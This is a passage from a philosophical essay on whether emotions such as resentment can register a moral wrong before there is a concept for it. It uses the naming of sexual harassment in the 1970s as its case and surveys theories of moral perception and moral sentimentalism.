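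Väyrynen, however, has a broad notion of inference, which covers premises that a person cannot articulate. He also allows that the transition might be more like recognising a pattern that one cannot describe, as when someone finds a used-car salesman untrustworthy but cannot say why. So both philosophers accept that people have quick moral responses they cannot explain. They still disagree, mostly about whether those responses depend on earlier moral beliefs for their content and support.

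Väyrynen's account still allows Wood an immediate moral response. If she already believed that people should not handle one another without permission, the professor's behaviour could have struck her at once as disrespectful, which is more specific than "not all right". But other background beliefs would have produced other responses. Connie Korbel, who classed men's passes as "that game", might have recognised each new one just as quickly and thought no more about it.

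Someone whose feelings conflict with her beliefs is harder to account for. Väyrynen discusses a person who still feels disgust at homosexual affection long after concluding that nothing is wrong with it. He says the disgust influences the experience more than the person's moral beliefs do. If he is right, an outlaw emotion that conflicts with a woman's own beliefs might work the same way. Her background beliefs would then not explain why the act strikes her as wrong, and we would need to know what the emotion itself was responding to.

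### Emotions as perceptions of value

According to the perceptual theory of emotion, an emotion is itself a way of perceiving value. On Tappolet's (2016) account, as presented in *Emotion and Perception*, fear is the experience of something as fearsome, disgust is the experience of something as disgusting, and other emotions follow the same pattern. An emotion is a perception only when it is fitting. In *Sentimental Perceptualism and the Challenge from Cognitive Bases*, Milona and Naar quote a moral example from Sabine Döring. When a person feels indignation at the harsh punishment of a toddler, it seems to her that the punishment is unjust, just as it seems to someone who sees a cat on a mat that the cat is there.

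Tappolet argues mainly by analogy between emotions and sensory experiences. Both feel like something, arise without a decision, usually respond to what is going on around a person, and can be correct or incorrect. Both can also resist what the person believes. Recalcitrant emotions persist despite a contrary belief, and in a well-known illusion two lines look unequal even to someone who has measured them. Tappolet admits that there is no organ for perceiving value and that culture shapes emotions far more than it shapes eyesight. She replies that people also perceive the position of their own limbs without anything much like an eye or an ear. She does not think much depends on whether emotions are called perceptions or quasi-perceptions.

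For unnamed wrongs, the most important part of the theory is that the evaluation in an emotion has *non-conceptual content*. Tappolet identifies concepts by the part they play in reasoning. A person can infer from "this cat is black" and "this crow is black" that at least two animals are black, because all three thoughts contain the concept black. Seeing does not require concepts. Someone looking at a paint chart can see differences between shades for which she has neither a word nor a concept, and what she sees varies continuously with the colours on the chart. Tappolet thinks that emotions represent values in a similar way. A sparrow can fear a cat without judging that the cat is fearsome, and a person can feel shame without the concept of the shameful. Concepts may still be necessary for what the emotion is about, since nobody can fear a financial meltdown without knowing what one is.

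Tappolet's argument supports only a weak comparison between Wood's resentment and seeing a shade she could not name. Tappolet claims that emotions vary continuously with value, but she means that they vary in intensity. It is appropriate to feel intense fear of a furious bull, for example, but not of a mildly irritated cow. Intensity varies along a single dimension, so it would have let Wood feel how bad the professor's conduct was, but not in what way it was bad. A mixture of emotions can be more informative. Susan Madar's sense of being both insulted and flattered, for instance, fits far fewer situations than anger does, though it is still much less fine-grained than colour perception.

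Seeing a shade is also different from being able to recognise it later. People can often tell two neighbouring shades apart side by side, but cannot say the next day which one they saw. So an experience can be very specific without helping the person recognise the next instance. By Tappolet's own definition, a woman who can reason that her boss has done *that* again, and will probably do it tomorrow, has at least the beginnings of a concept.

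### Does the emotion come too late?

Kevin Mulligan, Julien Deonna and Fabrice Teroni have all objected that emotions come too late to be someone's first contact with value, because an emotion can only react to something the person has already represented. Nobody can be afraid of a dog, for example, without first seeing or hearing it, or believing, remembering or imagining that it is there. Philosophers call this prior state the emotion's *cognitive base*. Deonna and Teroni argue that perception differs from emotion in this respect, because nobody needs earlier access to a tomato's redness to see it.

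Milona and Naar accept that emotions depend on cognitive bases, but their first response is "So what?" A person can't fear a bear without first being aware of it in some way, but she need not have thought about her reasons to avoid it. Her fear may therefore be what first makes her aware of the danger.

This is a good answer if the cognitive base contains only the bear. It does not answer a stronger objection, closer to Mulligan's, that people must somehow feel the value first and then react to it emotionally. But that objection assumes that people can be aware of a value before they judge anything. Even if it succeeds, it shows only that Wood's resentment was not what made her aware of the wrong, not that she needed a concept.

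Ralph Wedgwood raises a problem similar to Harman's argument about the cat. A mother arrives at school, sees other children mocking and pushing her son, and becomes angry. What she saw and her disposition to get angry at such things seem to explain her anger completely, without any mention of value. Milona and Naar reply that the same reasoning would show that nobody ever sees that a jar is round, because the light on the retina and the visual system seem to explain that experience completely too. The roundness matters because, without it, the light would not have been of the type that makes things look round. Similarly, the mother would still have been angry if the children had shoved her son into the mud or taunted him for being tall. Her anger depends on something these acts have in common, which may well include the reasons she has to help him or retaliate.

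The example suggests how someone could respond emotionally to outwardly different acts as alike without classifying them. If Wood was disposed to feel the same resentment at the touching and at the jiggling hand, she may have responded to them as alike before she classified them that way. But it is unclear why she would have been disposed to resent the right range of acts. Milona and Naar suggest that basic emotions such as fear and anger evolved to respond to signs of value. Evolution may have made people sensitive to threats and unwanted touch, but it can hardly have prepared them for a professor's power over an administrative assistant's job.

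The restriction to basic emotions limits the theory. Some perceptions seem to depend on concepts, such as seeing a well-camouflaged rabbit only after being told it is there. Milona and Naar warn against comparing emotions with these perceptions. If only people who had already made moral judgments could have emotions, emotions could not be the original source of moral knowledge. Milona and Naar therefore set aside emotions like indignation, which Jesse Prinz thinks requires the concept of injustice. Someone with no moral concepts can still feel plain anger, but she may learn from it only that she has reason to fight back. That falls a little short of "this is not all right", because a person can have reason to fight back against an animal that has done her no wrong.

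Wood had moral concepts, so this limit need not have applied to her. But her feelings would also have depended on how she understood what the professor was doing. If she had taken his touch for clumsiness, she would have had nothing to resent, and if she had taken it for flirting, she would have reacted to it as flirting. Milona and Naar explicitly allow for emotions in which the evaluation is non-conceptual but the cognitive base involves concepts. So someone fully capable of resentment could fail to feel it because she had a misleading description of the act.

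Some philosophers think emotions are evaluative but don't represent values. Milona (2021) describes Deonna and Teroni's view that emotions are evaluative attitudes without evaluative content. On this view, to resent an act is to take a certain stance towards it, and the act's wrongness is not part of what the resentment represents. Schroeter, Schroeter and Jones also argue, in *Do Emotions Represent Values?*, that the claim that emotions attribute values to things faces a serious explanatory challenge. If Deonna and Teroni are right, it would be misleading to say that Wood perceived a wrong, though she could still have responded to the professor's conduct as a wrong without knowing what kind of wrong it was.

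### Murdoch, McDowell and learning to see

Most of these theories start with an ordinary, non-moral perception and ask how a moral element is added to it. In *Moral Perception Beyond Supervenience*, Panizza (2019) traces the difficulties about moral perception to the assumption that we can truly perceive only what is physical and non-moral. The philosopher Iris Murdoch rejected that assumption and held that two people who differ morally may see different things from the start.

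Murdoch's best-known example is a mother-in-law who thinks her son has married beneath him. She finds the young woman unrefined and undignified, though she always behaves politely towards her. Then she begins to suspect that she is being snobbish and perhaps jealous, and tries to look again. Gradually she comes to see her daughter-in-law as refreshingly simple and spontaneous. The mother-in-law has changed, largely by trying out better words, while the young woman's behaviour has stayed the same.

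John McDowell took a related view in "Virtue and Reason" (1979), describing virtue as a sensitivity to what a situation requires, which people acquire through upbringing and which nobody could write down as rules. A kind person sees that a friend in trouble needs comfort, while someone else may notice the same distress without seeing any reason to act. McDowell later argued that concepts shape all human perceptual experience. If he is right, Wood could not have perceived a value before any of her concepts had shaped the experience.

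This tradition gives a more specific account than the others of what someone without the concept of harassment could perceive. She would see the act through the thick concepts she had, so it might look insulting, degrading or overfamiliar to her. If an official asked her to explain, she might fall back on a thinner summary, "not all right". Lou Edelman's imaginary line seems to fit this account quite well, since she knew what it meant to cross a line and used that idea to make sense of what her boss was doing.

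But those concepts, like the principles of Friedman's housewife, come from the same upbringing that taught people to treat such behaviour as a joke. Murdoch answers that people can correct their vision by attending more patiently and justly to what is in front of them. In her example, this effort leads to a more charitable view. Wood needed to be able to take a less charitable view of the professor, and a woman who had learned to think well of important men might have put just as much effort into excusing him. Murdoch does not say that attending justly must always lead to a charitable view, but her example gives little help in telling when it should not.

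What makes a person look again also matters. Toribio (2024), in *Seeing Wrongness*, examines the more recent theory that moral perception consists in patterns of attention to morally important features. Toribio argues that the evidence for it mainly reflects cognitive rather than perceptual processes, and that a good account must also explain what drives the attention. The mother-in-law in Murdoch's example looks again because she suspects her own motives. In Wood's case, the obvious candidate is her discomfort, which could have kept drawing her attention back to the professor even if she learned nothing very definite about him from it.

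Being the target may have given Wood a different advantage over an onlooker. Vanello (2025), in *Being Wronged and Understanding Moral Wrongness*, argues that people who have suffered a wrong can gain a distinctive understanding of it. They learn what it is like to endure the emotional pain of having to make sense of themselves and their lives as people who were wronged. A person can understand this without a label for the wrong, but she has to think of herself as wronged. The women at the speak-out who blamed themselves had felt a lot of pain but did not yet see themselves that way.

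## Is the idea of wrongness itself built out of feelings?

In theories of moral perception, the wrongness of an act is something a person might notice, possibly through a feeling. Sentimentalists think this gets the order of explanation backwards, because we can't say what it is for an act to be wrong, or to think it wrong, without mentioning reactions such as anger and guilt. If they are right, it is hardly surprising that Carmita Wood felt something before anyone around her had the concept of sexual harassment, because people make moral concepts out of feelings like hers. But sentimentalists disagree about how people do this, and some of their theories leave little room for feeling a wrong without a concept.

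The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Sentimentalism* (2014) introduces the idea with a story from the primatologist Frans de Waal. A French handyman spends a day putting a skylight into the roof of a neighbour he barely knows. He charges nothing for work worth over 600 euros, and the neighbour and his wife eat lunch in front of him without offering him any. A few days later the neighbour suggests they take a diving course together, which costs about 150 euros. The handyman hints that he can't afford it, and the neighbour goes alone. Most people who hear this feel negatively toward the neighbour and think he behaved wrongly, and sentimentalists hold that the feeling explains the thought.

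The claim that the idea of wrongness is built out of feelings could mean that emotions cause moral judgments, that moral judgments consist of emotions, that emotions determine which acts are wrong, or that emotions give people moral knowledge. A philosopher can accept one of these claims without the others. So a psychologist who finds that anger often leads people to condemn an act has not shown that anger is part of what "wrong" means.

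### Hume's particular uneasiness

In *Moral distinctions deriv'd from a moral sense* (1740), a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature*, Hume starts from the conclusion that reason alone cannot discover vice and virtue. He infers that we must tell them apart by some impression, and so that morality is "more properly felt than judg'd of". On his account, virtue pleases us and vice makes us uneasy, but the feeling is often so gentle that we mistake it for a thought.

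For Hume, to feel uneasy in the right way about a person's character is already to find it vicious. People don't infer the vice from their uneasiness, just as someone who enjoys a tune doesn't need a further step to find it beautiful. Taken literally, this means that finding someone vicious requires no moral concepts. Hume also thinks it absurd that nature would give people a separate instinct for every duty, since the number of duties is practically infinite, so he concludes that a few general principles must produce all our moral feelings. If so, those feelings could respond to conduct that nobody has yet classified.

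An obvious objection is that bad wine also causes uneasiness, and nobody thinks the wine is wicked. Hume replies that "pleasure" covers sensations that hardly resemble one another. Good wine and good music both please us, but we don't call the wine harmonious. He adds that even the pain people cause us is often not moral. An enemy's good qualities harm us, but we may still respect him for them. We have the feeling that makes us call a character good or evil only when we consider it in general, leaving our own interests aside. Hume admits that we easily confuse this feeling with those that come from self-interest, and that we usually think an enemy vicious.

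This is awkward for victims, whose own interests are involved. To feel the professor's vice in Hume's sense, Wood would have had to think of his conduct much as if he had done it to another woman. Hume thought people can feel what others feel through sympathy, and learn to correct it for distance and favouritism because they would otherwise keep contradicting one another in conversation. So the first feeling needs no concept, but the corrected feeling, which Hume relies on, depends on people talking to each other. It may also depend on who those people are. In 1798 Sophie de Grouchy, who had a similar theory of sympathy, observed that privileged people lack compassion if they have never been through what she called the "school of pain and adversity".

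### Feelings alone, or feelings and rules

Jesse Prinz is probably Hume's closest follower today. He uses "sentiment" for a lasting disposition to feel certain emotions about a kind of act. Someone who disapproves of stealing, for example, is disposed to feel angry when another person steals and guilty when she steals, and she has this disposition even when she is asleep. When something activates it, she feels one of these emotions, and on Prinz's theory the emotion is her judgment that the act is wrong. As Eggers (2022) explains in *Are emotions necessary and sufficient for moral judgement*, Prinz thinks such an emotion is both necessary and sufficient for a moral judgment.

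On this theory, a person or a society could easily feel a wrong they had no concept for. Susan Madar's confused anger at the supervisor who pinched her could already have been a judgment that he was acting wrongly, even though she could not have defended it. If thousands of switchboard operators had the same disposition, they would all have been making that judgment, even if they never discussed it with each other.

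Prinz's account runs into difficulty because it makes wrongness itself depend on such dispositions. He holds that an act is wrong if some observer has a sentiment of disapproval towards it, and right if some observer has a sentiment of approval. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that nearly everything has both critics and admirers, and so would be both wrong and right. Prinz's view also implies that if nobody had been disposed to mind what happened at Cornell, nothing wrong would have happened there. When Connie Korbel said that she hadn't realised what men were doing to her, she seemed to mean that she had missed something. Prinz can agree only if someone, perhaps Korbel herself, was disposed to disapprove all along.

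Shaun Nichols thinks that moral judgment depends on rules as well as feelings. He starts with a general ability to follow rules and emotional dispositions such as being upset when others suffer, neither of which is specifically moral. On his account, a rule counts as moral, and not just as a local convention, when it forbids a kind of act that people find upsetting anyway. Most people think hitting would be wrong even if a teacher allowed it, but they don't think this about talking in class. Nichols supports his theory with evidence that psychopaths, who lack the usual emotional response, are bad at telling the two kinds of rule apart. Joshua May replies that problems with reasoning explain psychopaths' moral judgments better. Nichols's theory has one clear advantage over Prinz's, because it allows for someone applying a moral rule without feeling anything at the time.

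In *Sentiment, intention, and disagreement*, Nichols defends this position against critics on both sides. Blair thinks Nichols doesn't need the rules, while Justin D'Arms thinks the account is too simple and that young children lack moral concepts even though they can use moral words to some extent. Nichols seems right to require something besides distress. The suffering an earthquake causes is extremely upsetting, but nobody thinks the earthquake did anything wrong.

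For Nichols, then, people who are upset by an act that breaks none of their rules have only distress, whether they are one person or a whole society. But a rule can cover harassment without mentioning it. A rule against putting one's hands on people would cover much of what the professor did to Wood, and Lou Edelman's imaginary line was a rule of her own. Neither would cover the professor jiggling his hand in his pocket. Nichols also argues that rules are more likely to survive and spread when they fit emotions that people already have. A rule against harassment would have had this advantage among women who were already upset by harassment, but not among men who thought it was a joke.

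### When anger makes sense

A person can be angry and also think her anger is unjustified. This is hard for Prinz to describe, because on his theory the anger is already her moral judgment. Other sentimentalists distinguish the judgment from the emotion. A review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews describes this position, neo-sentimentalism, as the view that moral judgments are about what merits certain emotions and are not emotions themselves.

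In Allan Gibbard's version, thinking that stealing is wrong means thinking it rational for thieves to feel guilty and for other people to resent them, unless the thief has an excuse such as ignorance or coercion. Thinking a feeling rational means accepting norms that permit it. For Gibbard, accepting a norm is a tendency to act and feel in ways that one is prepared to stand by in discussion, rather than a belief about the world. He thinks this tendency evolved because talking things over allowed people to coordinate.

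This fits Madar better. She was angry, but she half believed that she deserved no better, so she had not fully accepted norms under which her anger made sense. She felt angry about a wrong without quite judging it to be one. A whole society could be in the same position if many women were angry at their bosses but everyone, including them, accepted that such anger was silly. Gibbard's theory also plausibly describes what happened when the women in Ithaca compared experiences. They told one another that it made sense to be angry, and in doing so came to accept it. They could do this before they had a label, though probably not before they had some way to identify what they were angry about.

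David Wiggins and John McDowell agree that a wrong act merits a certain response and does not merely cause it, but they deny that the response comes first. In his lecture *Projection and Truth in Ethics*, McDowell (1987) criticised Simon Blackburn's view that people react to a world without values and then project their reactions onto it. Blackburn had written that realists see moral features as the parents of our sentiments, while Hume's followers see them as the children. McDowell suggested that the features and sentiments might instead be siblings, with neither coming first.

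McDowell's main example is humour. Projection explains the nauseating well enough, because we can say what nausea is without using the idea of the nauseating. To explain the funny in the same way, we would need to say what response we project onto a joke without using the idea of the funny. An inclination to laugh is not specific enough, because people also laugh when they are embarrassed. The right response is amusement, but it may be impossible to explain amusement except as finding something funny. If so, a child who learns to be amused is learning to find things funny, and neither the feeling nor the concept explains the other. McDowell does not insist that this is true of humour, only that if it is, a projective explanation faces a serious problem.

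On a no-priority view, nobody could have the complete response to a wrong without any grasp of the corresponding concept. But people can have a partial grasp. McDowell says that someone who has the concept of the comic has at least inklings of how it relates to other concepts, and can refine her sense of humour by working from those. Wood could likewise have started from the concepts of insult and overfamiliarity, felt that neither quite fit, and gradually improved both her concept and her feeling.

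A society with very few ethical concepts would be worse off. McDowell takes seriously Alasdair MacIntyre's worry that modern ethical concepts might be "too sparse and crude" for people to give each other moral reasons instead of pressuring each other. Yao (2024), in *Priorities*, points out that a person in such a culture would need new concepts and practices of reasoning, which philosophers could not provide on their own. Cornell in 1974 was nowhere near that badly off, but Wood's trouble at the benefits office was a little like this.

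Gert (2015), in *Moral sentimentalism*, mentions another possibility, that feelings pick out moral properties the way our sense of warmth picks out heat. People could tell hot things from cold ones long before anyone knew what heat was. This view would easily explain how someone could feel a wrong that she could not describe. But it would also mean that wrongness does not consist of feelings, just as heat does not consist of the sensation of warmth.

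### The circularity problem

McDowell's point about humour is a form of an old objection to sentimentalism, that its account of wrongness is circular. Suppose someone says that an act is wrong if it merits anger. People also get angry at vending machines and the weather, so she needs to say which sort of anger she means. The natural answer is anger that presents someone as having done wrong. If a man is angry that his friend has told people about his peculiar hobby, his anger presents the friend as having wronged him, not just as having talked. On this account, then, an act is wrong if it merits the feeling that it is wrong. This may well be true, but nobody who lacked the idea of wrongness could acquire it this way.

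Hume avoids the circle only if people can recognise his "particular kind" of uneasiness by how it feels. That seems doubtful, since anger at a thief does not feel much like shame at one's own cowardice, and some moral thoughts come with hardly any feeling. Wiggins and McDowell accept the circle. They were not trying to define wrongness in other terms, and they think it is still informative to say that wrongness and our responses have to be understood together. But anyone who says this can no longer claim that feelings come first.

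The circle is less of a problem for Wood's case than it looks, because it concerns only the thin concept of wrong, which she already had. We can therefore use people's anger at particular wrongs to explain, without circularity, how they arrived at the concept of sexual harassment. The circle is a more serious problem for the larger project of explaining how moral thought first arose from reactions that had no moral content.

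### Anger without the concept of wrong

In *Rational Sentimentalism* (2023), D'Arms and Daniel Jacobson argue that the shameful is what makes shame fitting, which is not always what causes shame. This account would be circular if they had to define shame in terms of the shameful, but they think they can identify the relevant emotions without using moral or evaluative concepts. Olson's 2023 review of the book lists thirteen "natural emotions" that D'Arms and Jacobson believe people have in every culture, including anger, guilt, fear, disgust and shame. They treat each as a psychological kind that a scientist could identify by its goal and by what it urgently inclines people to do. The goal of fear, for instance, is to avoid a threat, and a frightened person may run, freeze, or kick and shout. The goal of anger is retaliation.

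They support this with recalcitrant emotions, such as the terror of a passenger who knows that flying is safer than driving. If her fear included the judgment that flying is dangerous, she would believe both that it is and that it isn't. A simpler account is that fear is a motivational state that can persist whatever she believes. If anger is like this too, a person or even a whole society could be angry at an act without having the concept of a wrong.

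But this anger responds to too many things. D'Arms and Jacobson say that natural anger appraises something as an *offence*, and people can take offence at a fair criticism or a deserved defeat. The professor might have been offended if Wood had pushed his hand away. So "merits anger" no longer means the same as "is wrong". A sentimentalist about wrongness therefore seems to have to choose between a kind of anger that is specific enough but already includes the concept of wrongness, and a kind that doesn't include the concept but is too broad to explain it.

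D'Arms and Jacobson more or less accept this. They deny that guilt can account for wrongness either, and give the example of Agamemnon, who in Greek myth sacrificed his daughter Iphigenia so that his fleet could succeed at Troy. Even if he morally ought to have done this, they say, it would be fitting for him to feel guilty for betraying her, so an act can merit guilt without being wrong. Olson replies that the betrayal was wrong to some extent, even if the sacrifice was right all things considered, and that guilt is fitting to the same extent. That seems at least as plausible, and it would save the link between guilt and wrongness. But it doesn't help us identify guilt without using moral concepts.

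Olson also doubts that all anger aims at retaliation, since parents who are angry with their children don't usually want to get back at them. D'Arms and Jacobson say that decent people may be unaware of such motives. Wood's behaviour also looks less like retaliation than like avoiding a threat, since she asked for a transfer and then resigned. She may have been angry too, but an administrative assistant could not easily retaliate against a distinguished professor. If we identify anger by what it makes people do, we are likely to miss it when acting on it would be too risky for them.

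Yao makes a more fundamental objection, that deciding what anger is about is partly an ethical question. To say that it is about offences, rather than wrongdoing, being obstructed or being in someone else's power, we have to decide which of these really call for anger. Yao also thinks the theory implies that resentment, indignation and frustration are all one emotion. But there can be a great ethical difference between resenting someone and being cross with him. We also need to distinguish frustration from resentment to tell whether Wood felt wronged or merely thwarted.

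Other philosophers question whether the theory puts feelings first at all. Berker (2025), in *What Is Rational Sentimentalism?*, challenges the claim that we can't say when fear, pride or amusement is fitting without mentioning our responses. *The alchemists*, published the same year, doubts that D'Arms and Jacobson can both ground values in facts about human sentiments and treat those values as fundamental. Olson raises a more practical worry for anyone who wants to use anger as evidence. D'Arms and Jacobson defend anger partly because the concern behind it is deep (nearly impossible to get rid of) and wide (it shows up in many of our other commitments), but hostility to outsiders might be just as deep and wide. D'Arms and Jacobson answer that critical reflection undermines some human tendencies, but it might undermine some anger as well.

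### The moralistic fallacy

D'Arms and Jacobson are best known for warning against the *moralistic fallacy*, which is inferring that an emotion is unfitting because it would be morally wrong to feel it. Suppose a colleague gets the promotion you wanted. It may be mean of you to envy her, but she has something desirable that you lack, so your envy is fitting. Similarly, a sexist joke might be funny even if nobody ought to laugh at it. The warning does not depend on their theory of natural emotions.

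People who want a woman to stop being angry often argue that she has nothing to be angry about because her anger is unkind or will damage the department. Even if they are right about the unkindness or the damage, their conclusion doesn't follow. It is just as bad to infer that an emotion is fitting because it is good to feel it. Olson describes the example of a lorry driver who kills a child through no fault of his own. We may admire him for feeling guilty, but his guilt is not fitting, because he is not to blame. Jaggar's test for outlaw emotions can lead to the same mistake.

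The warning is easy to overuse. Yao discusses D'Arms and Jacobson's example of Ben, who is ashamed that his parents were impoverished immigrants. Beth tells him that he can't help who his parents are. D'Arms and Jacobson think this is the wrong kind of reason, because it doesn't bear on whether his shame is fitting. Yao replies that Beth may be telling him what is really worth being ashamed of, which bears directly on whether his shame is fitting. It is also no fallacy to call resentment unfitting because the act was not wrong. If resentment presents an act as a wrong, then whether it is fitting depends on whether the act was wrong.

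### The trodden hand

Strawson (1962), in *Freedom and Resentment*, uses an example to separate resentment from pain. Someone who steps on your hand by accident while trying to help you may hurt you just as much as someone who does it out of contempt. But you will normally resent the contempt far more, if you resent the accident at all, because you are reacting to the other person's attitude towards you. Sometimes that attitude is nearly all there is to the injury, as with a deliberate insult or the professor's jiggling hand, which never touched Wood.

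If all we knew about the incident was how much your hand hurt, we would have good evidence that something had happened to it, but no evidence of whether anyone had shown you contempt, because it would have hurt the same either way. The same is true of the pain in Wood's arm. Even if it had come on only when the professor was in the laboratory, that would have suggested that he was somehow the cause, but not that he was wronging her, since she might have been allergic to his pipe smoke.

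Strawson points out that some excuses remove resentment without easing the pain. If a man didn't mean to hurt us, or someone pushed him, he could have hurt us and still felt all the goodwill we ask of him. "He was only joking" often works the same way. A woman who accepts this excuse for her boss may stop resenting him, even if it is false, and still feel sick every morning. So the excuses a society favours can leave people distressed but no longer feeling wronged.

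Other pleas, such as "he's only a child", lead us to stop treating someone as a person we could resent. Strawson calls this the *objective attitude*, in which we see him as someone to manage, treat or cure, and can at most pretend to reason with him. People can also take this attitude toward the person complaining, as the listeners Marilyn Frye describes did when they responded to a woman's anger by discussing her mental stability.

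Strawson describes indignation as resentment on behalf of someone else. He thinks these reactions count as moral because we can have them when our own interests are not involved. Someone who demanded goodwill for himself but never for others would be a "moral solipsist", and Strawson doubts that such a person is possible. This may help explain why it mattered that the women in Ithaca heard one another's stories. A woman who had blamed herself for years could be indignant at what another woman's boss had done, and then find it hard to say why her own case was different.

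Strawson's account also suggests a way to pick out the relevant kind of anger without mentioning particular wrongs. Resentment is a response to ill will or indifference, so anger at a deserved defeat doesn't count. People can also resent contempt that takes a form nobody has named. But Strawson says resentment rests on a *demand* for regard, and a demand is more than a wish. Someone who demands regard presumably thinks others owe it to her, which is already very close to thinking they would wrong her by withholding it.

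## Can a person have the feeling without the concept?

If resentment rests on a demand for regard, as Strawson thought, perhaps nobody can resent an act until she has understood it in a certain way. Before that, she would feel something less definite, such as gloom or tension, which would become resentment only once she had interpreted it. *Anger and the politics of naming* (Scheman, 1980) is the classic argument that something like this happens.

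### Alice's anger

Scheman's example is Alice, who joins a consciousness-raising group, a small meeting where feminists compared their lives and looked for political explanations of what they had in common. Alice feels depressed and guilty. If asked, she would deny being angry and say she had no reason to be. As Mohanty explains in *The Epistemic Status of Cultural Identity* (1999), the other women suggest that her guilt and depression hide anger, and that anger would be justified in her situation. Alice comes to agree, and we might then say she has discovered that she was angry.

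Scheman thinks the group gives Alice a new description of her situation, in which she has something to be angry about, and her vague feelings then take shape as anger. She rejects the view that the anger was already fully formed inside Alice and the group just helped her find it. She points out that people who deny being angry often do so by denying that they would be justified in it, so Alice may discover her anger without looking inward at all. Scheman also suggests that someone who is irrationally angry may not feel anything very different from someone who isn't, and that the difference may be in which feelings they are ready to take as anger.

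If Carmita Wood was like Alice, she could have felt dreadful for years without resenting the professor, and begun to resent him only when she met Lin Farley's group. She might then have remembered the earlier feeling as resentment too.

Scheman's argument also makes it harder to use anger as evidence. If the group's account of Alice's life helped to make her angry, she can't then cite her anger as independent support for that account. A church that prized obedient wives might have turned the same misery into repentance. Scheman replies that if Alice had stayed at home, she would still have had "a hidden political framework that pretends not to be one". This is a fair defence of the group, but it only shows that Alice needs to check both interpretations.

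Mohanty thinks she can do that. If the group's description explains Alice's circumstances well, including the choices she has come to think of as hers, then she has learned something true in becoming angry. We would assess her husband's anger in the same way. If he feels betrayed because she goes to the meetings, his anger may be just as sincere, but whether it is justified depends on his views about women and on what he ignored in forming them. Mohanty is right that an emotion can depend on a theory and still be accurate, but its accuracy then depends mostly on how good the explanation is. Alice's depression before she met the group showed little more than that something was wrong.

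Interpretation can very plausibly sharpen an unfinished feeling or turn one feeling into another, but it is much less plausible that nobody is ever angry before she has interpreted her situation, since toddlers have tantrums. Alice also had the concept of anger when she arrived, and she knew what would justify it. She mainly needed to see that her own life might give her that justification. So the example suggests that a person may need an *interpretation* to feel resentment, but not that she needs a concept of the particular kind of wrong.

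### Is the emotion itself a judgment?

Jaggar held that emotions require concepts because they involve judgments. Martha Nussbaum goes further and says emotions are judgments. She defends this in "Emotions as Judgments of Value and Importance", which Solomon reprinted in *Thinking about Feeling* (2003). Love of All Wisdom's *emotions are not primarily judgements* (2021), a blog post by a former supporter of the theory, traces it mainly to the Stoic philosopher Chrysippus. On this theory, an emotion is a judgment about the value of something the person believes affects her well-being. A woman who has made no such judgment about the professor's conduct may have a racing heart but no emotion about what he did.

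Nussbaum's theory allows for more wordless feeling than this suggests. In *Upheavals of Thought* (2001) she revised the Stoic view so that it would apply to infants and animals, which can see something as good or bad for them without being able to put it into a sentence. Wood could have made this sort of judgment without a label. But seeing something as bad for oneself is only seeing a harm, and Nussbaum thinks anger also includes the thought that someone inflicted the damage wrongfully.

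Friedrich disagrees about anger. Nussbaum treats rage at a vending machine as a secondary case, in which we imagine that the machine owes us respect. Friedrich thinks this assumes what Nussbaum needs to show. In 1989 the psychologist Leonard Berkowitz reviewed evidence that people can get angry even at frustrations they consider reasonable, and most of us have been cross with an innocent stranger who was in our way. Friedrich uses D'Arms and Jacobson's term "cognitive sharpening" for what happens when people learn to explain their anger in moral terms. The explanation then affects how later anger feels, so it is easy to suppose that the moral thought was there from the start.

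Friedrich and Nussbaum disagree about whether simpler anger is real anger, but they are closer than they seem on whether a person could feel *wronged* without any idea of a wrong. Neither gives us a reason to think so, and Friedrich accepts that indignation and resentment, as many philosophers define them, involve a moral judgment.

### Feelings that no emotion word fits

Alice ends up with a feeling that has an ordinary name, but many feelings don't. In *Interpreting the Personal*, Campbell is mainly interested in these more personal and inchoate feelings. For Campbell, expressing a feeling is trying to communicate what something means to you. A woman who goes quiet whenever one colleague enters the room may be expressing something that none of the words "fear", "anger" or "dislike" quite describes.

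Burrow (2005), in *The Political Structure of Emotion*, reports that Campbell rejects the idea that a society's fixed categories define what its members feel. If they did, nobody could express anything that fell outside them. This is a useful reply to the view that people can have only the emotions their language provides for.

However, Campbell also thinks that a feeling becomes definite only when someone expresses it and another person responds. If a woman tries to express anger and her listener says, "You're just bitter," then on Campbell's view she has not succeeded in being angry, although the same words and gestures might have succeeded with someone else. Even one listener's response can leave a person unsure what she feels. Marilyn Frye had said that anger needs uptake to work as a social act, but Campbell thinks uptake is part of what makes the feeling anger.

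Burrow objects that the woman could not then complain that the listener had dismissed her anger, because there would have been no anger to dismiss. The people with the best reason to avoid her complaint would also have the power to decide what she felt. Campbell does say that an emotion need only be *expressible*, and that people sometimes conceal emotions they have. Burrow replies that this leaves it unclear what determines which emotion a person is concealing.

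She also questions Campbell's comparison with language. Donald Davidson explained how an observer can learn what a word refers to by noticing what the speaker is responding to when she says it. This works because speakers use a word roughly the same way each time. But one jealous person laughs nervously, another clutches her husband and another drinks too much. An observer would have to know what each action meant to the person doing it, and Campbell herself says that no set of conventions can supply that knowledge.

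Burrow agrees that people come to understand their emotions partly by talking about them, so she asks which listeners help. People with similar experiences may first need to talk among themselves, away from people who dismiss them, and later negotiate with people whose lives are different. She doesn't think supportive listeners should approve of everything. Some people are angry or bitter most of the time, and she thinks people who trust their feelings must also be willing to look at the situation again.

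Listeners can make a feeling clearer, steadier or more confused, but it seems they rarely create it. A woman whose boss keeps touching her may tense up at the sound of his footsteps before she has expressed her feelings to anyone. If he calls her bitter, she may doubt that she is angry, but she will probably still tense up.

### From "this feeling" to a public concept

In *Closing the Conceptual Gap in Epistemic Injustice*, Fürst (2023) questions whether people in Wood's position lacked concepts. She argues that they often have a *phenomenal concept*, which picks out an experience by what it is like to have it. The idea comes from the debate about whether the mind is physical. In Frank Jackson's example, a scientist named Mary knows all the physical facts about colour vision but has never seen red. When she first sees a ripe tomato, she can think, "So red looks like *this*."

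Fürst says that a person can acquire a phenomenal concept just by having the experience and paying attention to it. Wood could therefore have thought "this feeling again" each time the professor came near her, without knowing what to call it. This concept would be fully private, because she would be using a sample of the feeling to think about that kind of feeling. She therefore could not simply tell anyone else what it was.

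Fürst describes two steps by which people can get from there to a concept that anyone can use. The first is to find others who have had the experience. To explain sea diving to someone who has never tried it, a person might compare it to diving in an enormous, peaceful swimming pool. Similarly, a woman can describe what the man did and mention related feelings that do have names, such as unease, intimidation and threat. Her listener may then say that the same thing has happened to her.

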